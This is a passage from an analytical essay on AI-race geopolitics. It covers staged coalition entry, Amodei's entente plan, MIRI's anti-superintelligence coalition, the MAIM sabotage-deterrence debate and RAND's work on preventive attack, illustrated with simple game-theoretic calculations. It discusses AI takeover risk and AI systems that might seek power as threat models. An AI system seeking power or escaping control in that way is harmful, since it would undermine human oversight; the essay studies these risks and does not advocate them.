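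### Joining at once and joining in steps

NATO's enlargement plans bring in new members in stages, and the formula shows why this might help. Suppose four states plan to join Bloc A, and each would reduce Bloc B's chance of winning a war by 0.03. If all four join next year, the chance falls by 0.12. Attacking now is worth 0.3 to Bloc B, while waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.262, so it attacks. If only one state joins next year, waiting can be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.343, and Bloc A can make an offer that prevents an attack. The same is true in each following year.

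During the four years it takes to bring everyone into the coalition, Bloc A still has to offer Bloc B enough of the prize to keep it at peace. That share is about 0.57 in the first year, then 0.54, 0.51 and 0.48. Once the coalition is complete, Bloc B can expect only 0.18.

Each step also has to be smaller if Bloc B can react faster. If Bloc B can decide to attack in any month, instead of once a year, the largest drop a concession can offset is about 0.006 per month. Even one new member would then have to join gradually, over about five months.

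Slow shifts can cause wars too. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between states as a cause of war, and such growth is often gradual. In the example, small steps keep the peace only because Bloc A compensates Bloc B in advance for each one. Suppose Bloc A instead gives Bloc B only a share equal to its current chance of winning, which is 0.5 at first, 0.47 after one state has joined, and so on. With four new members, waiting is still worth about 0.41 to Bloc B. But if thirteen states join at a rate of one a year, waiting is worth slightly less than 0.3, and Bloc B does best to attack at the start. The steps are no larger than before, so without compensation, the total shift matters as well as its speed.

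### Coalitions that want to build advanced AI

Nobody has tested this theory on an AI coalition, so applying it to one is inference. The best-known plan for such a coalition, sometimes called the "entente", is a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, its isolated adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same deal.

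If Benson and Smith are right, the order of events in this plan is a problem. In their model, the allies have to compensate a rival before the balance shifts, because the rival won't trust later offers. In Amodei's plan, the strongest adversaries lose access to chips first and become willing to accept the offer only when they face a superior force. In the years between, they are worse off than before and expect to become weaker still. Katzke and Futerman also argue that advocates who openly call for "robust military superiority" give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

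Admitting members gradually would help an AI coalition less than an ordinary alliance. When a state joins NATO, the shift in power comes mainly from its forces and its promise to fight. In an AI coalition, most of the shift could come from the system that the members build together. Even if the coalition admitted members over ten years, power could still shift suddenly in the month when the system started working. The coalition would then remain exposed until the system was finished, well after the members had signed.

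Unlike Georgia in 2008, many of the coalition's likely members, including the NATO countries, Japan and South Korea, already have defence treaties with the United States. A rival that attacked their territory while the coalition was being built would therefore risk war with the United States. Taiwan, with its chip industry, is the obvious exception. Its defence treaty with the United States, which China tried to prevent in 1954, ended in 1980, and the United States has no formal obligation to defend the island. It is also much less clear that existing guarantees would deter cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

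The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's essay. He calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Both would lose, he argues, because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks that if the West adopts the strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety.

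Tegmark instead proposes that each country develop "tool AI", controllable systems that serve specific purposes, under national safety standards. Developers would have to hold back AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to do the same.

Tegmark's objection is mostly about losing control of AI, but it also affects the incentive to attack. If Bloc B's leaders agree with him, no offer to share the benefits can reassure them, because they don't expect there to be any. They would have a stronger reason to stop Bloc A. They would also have a better chance of persuading it to stop itself, but only if Bloc A's leaders came to share his view. As he acknowledges, supporters of the entente accept that AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control.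 A supporter who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is the more likely disaster could reasonably accept a greater risk of AI takeover.

### Coalitions that want to stop superintelligence

Some proposals would have states pool their power to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. *The Coalition* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition probably led by the United States and China, and compares it to wartime alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat. Its examples include Britain and the Soviet Union, which allied against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

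The examples show that deep hostility needn't prevent a coalition, but they are less useful for judging whether one would form in time. Churchill welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally after Germany had invaded it, whereas governments would have to recognise superintelligence as a threat before anyone had built it. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat is not clear or external, but expects it to become clearer with time.

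MIRI also distinguishes its coalition from a mutual defence pact such as NATO, which tries to deter an attack. MIRI thinks the promise of wealth and power will attract some builders too strongly for deterrence to work, so its coalition would have to make building superintelligence impossible. The draft treaty allows military action as a last resort. A government that hoped to build superintelligence would therefore see the coalition as a threat to its plans from the moment it began to form, and would want to finish building superintelligence first or break up the coalition.

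The coalition's exposure depends a lot on who joins. If both the United States and China joined, no outsider would be strong enough to stop them by force. If either stayed out, the coalition would need other sources of strength. In a separate post, MIRI argues that it could work without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. But it would be most exposed before it secured this control, when its intentions were public and it could not yet fully enforce its rules.

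Middle powers, which are too weak to win the race, have even more reason to worry about this period. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI will improve fastest. A middle power can either ally with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its independence after winning, or help prevent anyone from winning.

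Under a later proposal by the same group, middle powers would try to do this without the superpowers' help at first. They would sign an agreement that took effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware and software with non-members, and jointly impose penalties that grew from sanctions to complete economic isolation as an outsider's research became more dangerous. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence.

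The 20% threshold is a sensible way to reduce exposure, since early signatories wouldn't have to confront a superpower while they were few. However, all the restrictions begin at once rather than gradually, so a superpower that saw the coalition approaching 20% would know when to act.

The attacker would be a strong leader protecting its monopoly. Some analysts consider this a likelier motive for preventive attack than fear of falling behind. The attacker might not need force, because the United States could threaten or reward potential members one at a time, before they could respond together. The proposal's defenders suggest heavy penalties for members who leave, but these would probably also make states slower to join. They also accept that economic pressure may fail against a government that expects a decisive advantage within a few years.

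### Making the exposed period safer

An excluded rival would want to attack before the coalition's guarantees take effect or its AI system works, while a dominant leader would want to attack before the coalition controls enough chips or trade to constrain it. Measures that reassure one may not reassure the other, but they mostly work by changing the size, speed or value of the coming shift in power.

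Gradual entry makes each shift smaller. Its main drawback is that the last states to join stay unprotected the longest, and a slower process gives a rival more time to attack them. With AI, the members would also have to limit the system's power or develop it in stages that a rival could see and respond to, which means giving up some of the lead they formed the coalition to get.

Delay also creates a problem for coalitions against superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that monitoring is possible only because building superintelligence requires a large industrial effort. He thinks better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If so, a coalition that expands slowly for safety may be too late to be useful.

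An early guarantee protects a future member before it has fully joined. It works only if the guarantor can act on it. Britain promised in 1939 to defend Poland but couldn't protect it when Germany invaded. The guarantor also risks having to fight for a state that has so far contributed little. Benson and Smith show that a reluctant ally may join an alliance that it knows could drag it into war, if it expects the alliance to be in force before an attack comes. In an AI coalition, the guarantee would also have to define an attack, since a promise that covered only armed invasion would leave members open to sabotage.

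The coalition could also offer the rival membership or a share of the benefits. Such offers correspond to the concessions in the model, and in principle they address the fear that drives an attack. But the coalition has to make the offer early, while the rival can still act if the coalition breaks its word. Early membership would give the rival access to research it might use to build its own system. A share of the profits is safer to give, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears for its survival.

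The research organisation Forethought, which has looked at the same problem for middle powers, suggests that they secure access to the most advanced AI and find ways to make the deal hard to reverse. It mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them. It also suggests that middle powers build factories, robots and chip plants that a leader in AI would need, and that those with nuclear weapons keep their ability to retaliate. If these measures worked, the leader would have to keep its promises because breaking them would do it serious harm. But the leader would have to accept a vulnerability it could otherwise avoid, and it is not obvious why it would agree to this while ahead.

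## The case that threats of sabotage keep the race stable

Forethought proposes that a leading bloc make itself vulnerable, but the case for MAIM starts from the claim that every leader is already vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a capable state can sabotage any large AI project and that rivals would have strong reasons to do so. They conclude that a government that understands this will not try to dominate the others by building superintelligence alone.

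### How the threat works

They argue that Bloc B is in danger whether or not Bloc A can control what it builds. If Bloc A loses control, the system may threaten everyone's survival. If Bloc A keeps control, it can use the system to dominate Bloc B. Better safety research in Bloc A would therefore do little to reassure Bloc B, because it would make loss of control less likely but domination more likely.

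Bloc B also has the means to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the hardware comes from fragile supply chains. Bloc A could reduce these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

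Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default because they think the resulting deterrence works without a treaty, as long as states recognise the situation they are in.

A short calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let $p$ be the chance that it stops the project. Compared with holding back, Bloc A gains $V$ if it achieves dominance and loses $K$ if it tries and fails. It holds back if

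$$pK > (1-p)V, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{V}{V+K}.$$

If $V = 10$ and $K = 3$, sabotage has to work at least 77% of the time for the threat to deter. If $V = 100$ and $K$ is still 3, it has to work 97% of the time. MAIM works better against a government that is already somewhat afraid of losing control of its own project, because that fear lowers the success rate sabotage needs. Suppose $V = 10$, $K = 3$, and Bloc A thinks a finished system has a 40% chance of escaping its control, which would be a loss of 10. Finishing is then worth only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and sabotage that works 40% of the time is enough.

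Hendrycks and colleagues think it will take work to keep the standoff calm. They want states to say in advance which responses they might use and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyber capabilities would give states an alternative to missiles. Putting data centres in remote places would keep cities out of danger if a strike happened. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, and controls on chip smuggling would keep the most dangerous systems away from groups that threats can't deter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if states can't see enough of each other's projects or disrupt them reliably enough, they can work to improve both abilities.

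### Acting before the deed

Under nuclear mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack. Retaliation can't undo the attack, so it is useful only if the prospect of it deters the attacker beforehand. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project before it is finished, which removes the danger if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of preventive attack deters mainly by making the project likely to fail.

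This difference matters for the objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025). They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective: a clear red line, attacks that are easy to see coming, attacks that are easy to attribute, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that almost always succeeds, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and a shared understanding of all this. They find each feature missing or doubtful for AI.

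Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage can delay a project even if nobody knows who did it, and Bloc B doesn't need forces that survive a first strike if it acts before Bloc A has attacked anything. They seem right about both. The risk of losing control of AI arguably supports their case too, because it gives states another reason to stop a reckless project. But a state planning preventive sabotage still needs a recognisable red line, information about its rival's progress, a good chance of success, and a rival who understands the threat. It may need the red line and the information more than a retaliating state does, because a government that has suffered a nuclear attack knows that the attack happened, while one considering sabotage has to judge a system that doesn't exist yet.

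Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a deeper objection to the comparison in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that nuclear peace came from neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalizes first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid, and that nuclear deterrence itself has survived considerable strain on its assumptions. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM fails because the analogy does, but it doesn't address Mazarr's worry that a peace based on readiness to strike first will be fragile.

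### What has to be true together

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and critics have not always been sure which one they were answering. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separated the two. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, though he notes that Russia might have more reason to attack, because it has less hope of competing. The forecast needs three claims, and he gives a probability for each:

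- China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If China expects this, it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The probability that all the claims are true is about 25%. For the forecast to be more likely than not, each claim would need a probability of about 80%.

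These are one person's estimates. They put the chance of China carrying out effective sabotage at 42%, and the chance of the United States refusing to back down if that happens at 40%. He doesn't point it out, but this implies that effective sabotage would lead to a confrontation in two out of five cases and to restraint in the rest.

The estimates also fit poorly with the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States expects sabotage and never makes a bid. In that case, there would be no attack or delay to measure. Delaney recognises that a government convinced of all three claims might decide not to race, at least visibly, so his 25% may understate how often the threat alone would work.

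The claim about China's expectations depends on the speed of AI progress. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would leave time to react, but adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal whatever it failed to build. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability once AI systems take over AI research.

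Mazarr thinks a sudden transition is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state control over the rest. Early in 2026 he saw little sign that either government expected a sudden transition. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that this matters less than it seems, because intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but a much weaker reason to expect leaders to order a serious attack over a danger they don't believe in.

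Delaney thinks the United States might back down because its voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make concessions easier by limiting its own AI projects. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. Even a good offer might fail, because American politicians could portray accepting it as surrender, or dismiss the threat since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

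### Whether the threat is credible

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected within days of MAIM's publication that its threat of sabotage was not credible. Mazarr later summarised the objection: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the builder can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

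The inequality for deterring attacks shows how much this matters. Bloc B gains from sabotage only if

$$pL > c + qR,$$

where $L$ is the harm it expects from Bloc A's finished system, $c$ is the cost of the attack, and $q$ is the chance of retaliation that does harm $R$. Let $p = 0.8$, $c = 1$ and, for a nuclear war, $R = 100$. If $L = 10$, a 7% chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to prevent the sabotage. If Bloc B's leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, so that $L = 100$, it takes a 79% chance. Much of the dispute over credibility is really about how leaders would compare those two outcomes.

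Supporters of MAIM rely here on the escalation ladder, in which Bloc B starts with small acts that are unlikely to provoke a nuclear response and goes further only if Bloc A ignores them. Each step makes the next threat more believable and gives Bloc A a chance to stop. This addresses the objection that Bloc B would have to go straight from warnings to missile strikes. It addresses the problem Wildeford and Delaney raise less well, because the mildest acts may not stop the project and the most effective ones are the easiest for Bloc A to deter. One of MAIM's defenders, replying beneath their essay, called a threat of all-out retaliation against saboteurs a "plausible though destabilizing option" for the builder.

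Critics also doubt that governments would see bombing a company's data centres as an acceptable response to training an AI system, which is a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. CNAS has listed such a strike among American options, which gives this some support, although the reaction suggests that attitudes have not changed very far.

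Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. Many governments might find this argument persuasive, but it conflicts with the usual legal view that self-defence requires an imminent attack.

Rehman and colleagues also object that Bloc A may have nothing extra to lose by defying the threat. If it obeys, it gives up its programme, and sabotage would only take away that same programme. $K$ in the formula for $p$ above is then zero, so only completely reliable sabotage would deter a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined builder. Bloc A would have to divert resources into protection, might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it fortified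 its project.

This is a retreat from the claim that nobody would dare to make a bid, though they still believe that no state would in practice. They could give a stronger answer. A state that holds back under MAIM keeps its ordinary AI industry, which it might lose if it provoked an attack, so $K$ is probably well above zero. But this answer works only if states can agree on what counts as ordinary AI.

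### Red lines

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), takes his standards from the general theory of deterrence, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as a faulty nuclear analogy. He gives seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
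4. It is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is larger than the gain from crossing the line.
7. The rival pays attention to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's hardest problem is where to draw the red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a large fleet of AI systems that do AI research without human help. Abecassis considers this about as late as a state could react, because a rival might gain a decisive advantage soon afterward. A builder could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. A system that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, so it is hard to forbid one and allow the other. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and its abilities may grow after training.

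Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. If the gap turns out to be shorter, states can use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier line. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots, who remain cautious near NATO countries although nobody has defined what would get them shot down.

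These examples show that a vague threat can deter. They are less helpful for understanding how to deter gradual change, because a blackout is obvious when it happens, whereas a laboratory can automate slightly more of its research every month. Vagueness might make Bloc A more careful, but it might also lead Bloc B to attack over something Bloc A thought was permitted.

The plan for monitoring the line is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But Abecassis notes that without inspections, Bloc B can't see whether Bloc A has crossed the line, so it can't credibly threaten to respond. Bloc B could threaten other targets until Bloc A opened its projects to inspection, though he regards this as close to blackmail and apparently without precedent.

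Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial solution. States already spy on one another, and even when Bloc B can't see inside the project, it can see a refusal to allow inspections and could treat that as a warning sign. But a company or government may refuse for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. This solution also doesn't settle how much spies could learn, which is the main concern of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

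Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, and a delay seems a small loss to risk for a chance at world domination. To deter a determined builder, Bloc B might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and raise the risk of war. One consideration he sees in MAIM's favour is that governments are often cautious, and might avoid a project that was likely to end in an expensive failure even if the expected gain was positive.

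### Whether the standoff has a stable equilibrium

Some critics use game theory to argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one side could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Neither side gains by launching its missiles in a nuclear standoff, but the prize in an AI race might be so large that a bid for dominance is always worth trying. A rival that expects the bid will then want to attack.

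If a government places infinite value on dominance, only the certainty of sabotage can deter it from making a bid. But that government would also accept any risk of nuclear war to achieve dominance, so the same assumption would make nuclear deterrence fail. If the value is finite, the result depends a great deal on what Bloc B can see.

In the earlier example, Bloc A gains 10 from dominance and loses 3 from a failed bid. Suppose that Bloc B loses 10 if Bloc A succeeds, and that an attack by Bloc B always works but leaves Bloc B 1 worse off. If Bloc B attacks while Bloc A is holding back, Bloc A loses 1.

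If Bloc B can see a bid begin, it will attack, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Bloc A knows this and holds back, so no attack takes place. In this example the outcome is stable, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. It is the outcome MAIM's supporters have in mind.

If Bloc B can't see whether a bid has begun, the stable outcome disappears. Bloc B has no reason to attack if Bloc A reliably holds back, but Bloc A then has an incentive to make a bid if Bloc B never attacks. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. Bloc A makes a bid 10% of the time and Bloc B attacks 83% of the time, so in three cases out of four Bloc B attacks a project that was not a bid for dominance.

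The example shows that the critics are partly right, although real governments don't choose by rolling dice and the exact figures depend on the payoffs. An equilibrium exists, as it does in every game with finitely many players and options, but it can be terrible. It resembles the "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" that Rehman and colleagues warn of, with each side watching the other so anxiously that mistakes become likely. Mazarr adds that states have a reason to hurry, because one that finishes before its rival attacks may be able to prevent any later attack.

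Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see inspections, agreed warnings and constant communication as ways to reduce it. The example supports both points, since the payoffs don't depend on a doctrine and giving Bloc B a clear view makes the good outcome possible.

However, following MAIM's advice against fortifying AI projects would keep them vulnerable to sabotage. In this example, if Bloc A protected its project so well that an attack had less than a 10% chance of working, Bloc B would no longer gain by attacking, and Bloc A would be free to finish. Anyone who thinks a finished system would overturn the balance of power therefore has reason to prefer leaving projects exposed. Mazarr doesn't think it would, and prefers protection combined with mutual promises of restraint.

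### How long deterrence could last

Even a stable standoff might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that sabotage could slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Bloc B can threaten a large data centre, but it can't easily prevent researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. As algorithms and chips improve, and as developers learn to train systems across many smaller sites, a project will eventually be able to build a system more capable than today's best without a large data centre.

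They also expect the milder forms of sabotage to become harder. A leading project could use many AI systems to find and repair its own security flaws, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left, and one might fire them at a data centre because it was mistaken about what was happening inside. Carrying out the threat would therefore become more dangerous as the systems it was meant to prevent came closer to being built.

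Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that MAIM is temporary. They want it to hold for some years, until states can replace spying and sabotage with agreed verification. They think the threat of sabotage would help bring this about, because states have little reason to accept inspections without pressure, and little reason to trust a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. Their position can therefore accommodate the objection that deterrence only buys time, but it requires verification to be ready before better algorithms, dispersed computing and stronger defences make the threat ineffective.

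Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these more easily, and limits on chipmaking would also slow some of the hardware progress that weakens the threat over time, though better algorithms would still weaken it. Under this proposal, states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas MAIM's original supporters hope to keep ordinary development going.

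Whether the extra time is worth the danger depends partly on what researchers could do with it. They might make progress on alignment, getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is a real benefit, but worry that states in a long standoff would want AI systems built to prevail over an adversary, which might encourage the systems to seek power. They can't say which effect would be larger.

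Delaney compares three possible outcomes: sabotage escalates to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that someone values a good future led by the United States at 1, a good future shared with China at 0.8, and both nuclear war and failed alignment at 0. If a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, it is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the race. Sabotage is then worth the risk only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 11%. If the slowdown would instead raise the chance of solving alignment from 20% to 50%, the limit is 50%. Delaney's own estimates imply a 40% chance that the United States would refuse to back down after effective sabotage, though only some of those confrontations would become nuclear wars.

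## The case that retaliation and resilience make attack unlikely

MAIM depends on a threat against the builder, but several researchers at RAND put more weight on the threat of retaliation against the attacker. They argue that a state that strikes a major power's AI project has to expect that power to hit back, so most governments that fear a rival's progress will still wait. In their view, a builder can encourage them to wait by making its project hard to destroy.

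### What an attacker would have to believe

The fullest version of this argument comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from May of that year. They suppose that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would do to relations between states. In their account, the temptation to attack depends on four variables:

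- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

The sabotage inequality from the discussion of MAIM shows how these variables combine. Split the harm $L$ that Bloc B expects from Bloc A's finished system into the chance $s$ that the system would bring a decisive shift in power, the chance $h$ that Bloc A would then use its power against Bloc B, and the harm $M$ that this would do. Bloc B gains from an attack only if

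$$p \cdot s \cdot h \cdot M > c + qR,$$

where $p$ is again the chance that the attack works, $c$ its cost, and $q$ the chance of retaliation that does harm $R$. Suppose that domination and nuclear war would each do harm of 100, and that $c$ is 1. If $s$ and $h$ are 0.5 and $p$ is 0.3, a 6.5% chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to make the attack a mistake. If Bloc B's leaders put all three at 0.9, it takes a 72% chance.

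Probably the best argument that war is unlikely is that moderate doubts on each point multiply into a strong reason to wait. But the doubts may not be independent. A leader who came to believe that AGI would transform the balance of power might also become more suspicious of what a rival would do with it, in which case $s$ and $h$ would rise together.

In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark quotes a similar argument from a later version of the paper. In that version, the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war, since such a war might destroy their state anyway.

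Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from this that much depends on how fast AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. He also thinks people who advise governments face an awkward choice, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed and hoping for stability is hard to defend.

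Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: irresistible offensive weapons, defences that even a large nuclear attack could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Economic growth would presumably take the longest to turn into military power, so it gives a rival the least reason to act immediately. Writing in September 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

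Nobody knows which of these powers, if any, AGI would provide. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on past shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that this uncertainty might lead some leaders to act because they can't rule out the worst, and others to refuse to run a large risk over a danger whose size and date are unclear.

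### How unlikely, and what kind of attack

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. (A low probability can still add up. If the chance of war were 2% a year, it would be about 18% over a decade.)

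The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both of the working paper's conclusions, but its abstract widens the subject from preventive war to "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". The abstract still applies "low in absolute terms" only to war, so a government could accept the paper's main finding and still expect a good deal of sabotage.

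This only partly reconciles the RAND finding with Delaney's estimate of a 42% chance of effective Chinese sabotage. His figures also imply about a one in six chance that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is hard to call low when the result could be a world war.

The four variables suggest some reasons why a state might be more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what such a system can do, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI would also face weaker rivals, so an attack would be more likely to work and might do it less harm. On the other hand, it has less to lose by not attacking, because a rival that caught up would end its dominance but would not necessarily dominate it.

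Suppose a state with AGI would suffer only half the harm assumed in the first example if a rival caught up and turned on it, so that $M$ is 50. It puts the probability that the rival's system would change the balance of power at 0.9, the probability that the rival is hostile at 0.5, as before, and the probability that an attack would work at 0.6. The left side of the inequality is then 13.5, compared with 7.5 for the state that is behind in the first example. The state with AGI would attack at any chance of nuclear retaliation below 12.5%, about twice the earlier limit, even though it has half as much at stake.

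The comparison is sensitive to these numbers, and a state whose lead kept growing might not need to attack anyone. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, also expects nuclear weapons to restrain a state that has AGI. But if Burdette and Demelash are right about the motive, the leader is more likely to attack than to be attacked. Much of the advice on protecting the leading project would then address the less likely kind of war. In the more likely kind, the state trying to catch up would need resilience and a credible threat of retaliation.

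### Making an attack fail

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways the leader in the race can avert an attack into three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

Protection can mean intercepting an attack, hiding or disguising the target, hardening it against damage, or having enough spare capacity to carry on. Allies can provide some of that capacity. Making a building resist a missile takes very different work from making software resist a hacker or an employee resist a bribe.

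Spare capacity can make an attack much less likely to stop a project. Suppose an attack on one site succeeds 60% of the time, and the project survives as long as one site does. If the project has a single site, an attack stops it 60% of the time. If it has five, and success at one doesn't affect the others, attacking all five stops it only 8% of the time. But if all five rely on one supplier, and an attack on that supplier also succeeds 60% of the time, the four extra sites add little protection.

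One weakness Mueller identifies is that an AI industry has many points of attack, and a rival can choose whichever one the builder neglected. Another is that the builder bears most of the burden in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks. It has to spend money, and it progresses more slowly because tight security and duplicated investment are inefficient. The more a government values finishing first, the less willing it will be to accept the delay.

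The United States has an advantage in resilience because its AI industry is already large and varied. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, recommend building on this with "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if AGI turns out to depend on very large computing facilities. But American companies own most of these facilities, and Mueller expects them to resist spending on resilience unless someone convinces them the danger is real.

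### Making an attack too costly

Threatening to punish an attacker may be cheaper than protecting everything, especially for a state that already pays for large armed forces. In an ordinary invasion, the defender can inflict much of the punishment on the invading army. An attack on an AI project would probably risk few of the attacker's troops, so the defender has to threaten the attacking country itself.

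A threat to damage the attacker's AI industry in return would probably not be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race has the less valuable programme, so it might welcome an exchange in which both sides lose theirs. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The defender therefore has to make a credible threat of something worse.

Deterring the largest attacks may be fairly easy. Crippling the American AI industry with kinetic attacks would take far more than a few limited strikes with low casualties, and even a small chance of a nuclear response to an assault on that scale would worry most leaders. Mueller thinks much the same is true of China, despite its smaller nuclear arsenal. But nuclear retaliation must be out of the question below some level of attack, and neither side is likely to know that level in advance.

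Threats of more limited punishment need more support to be believable. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or place likely targets near civilian populations, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Placing targets near civilians makes sense if the aim is to prevent every attack. MAIM's advice is instead to put data centres in remote places, because attacks are a usable threat only if the risk to civilians is small.

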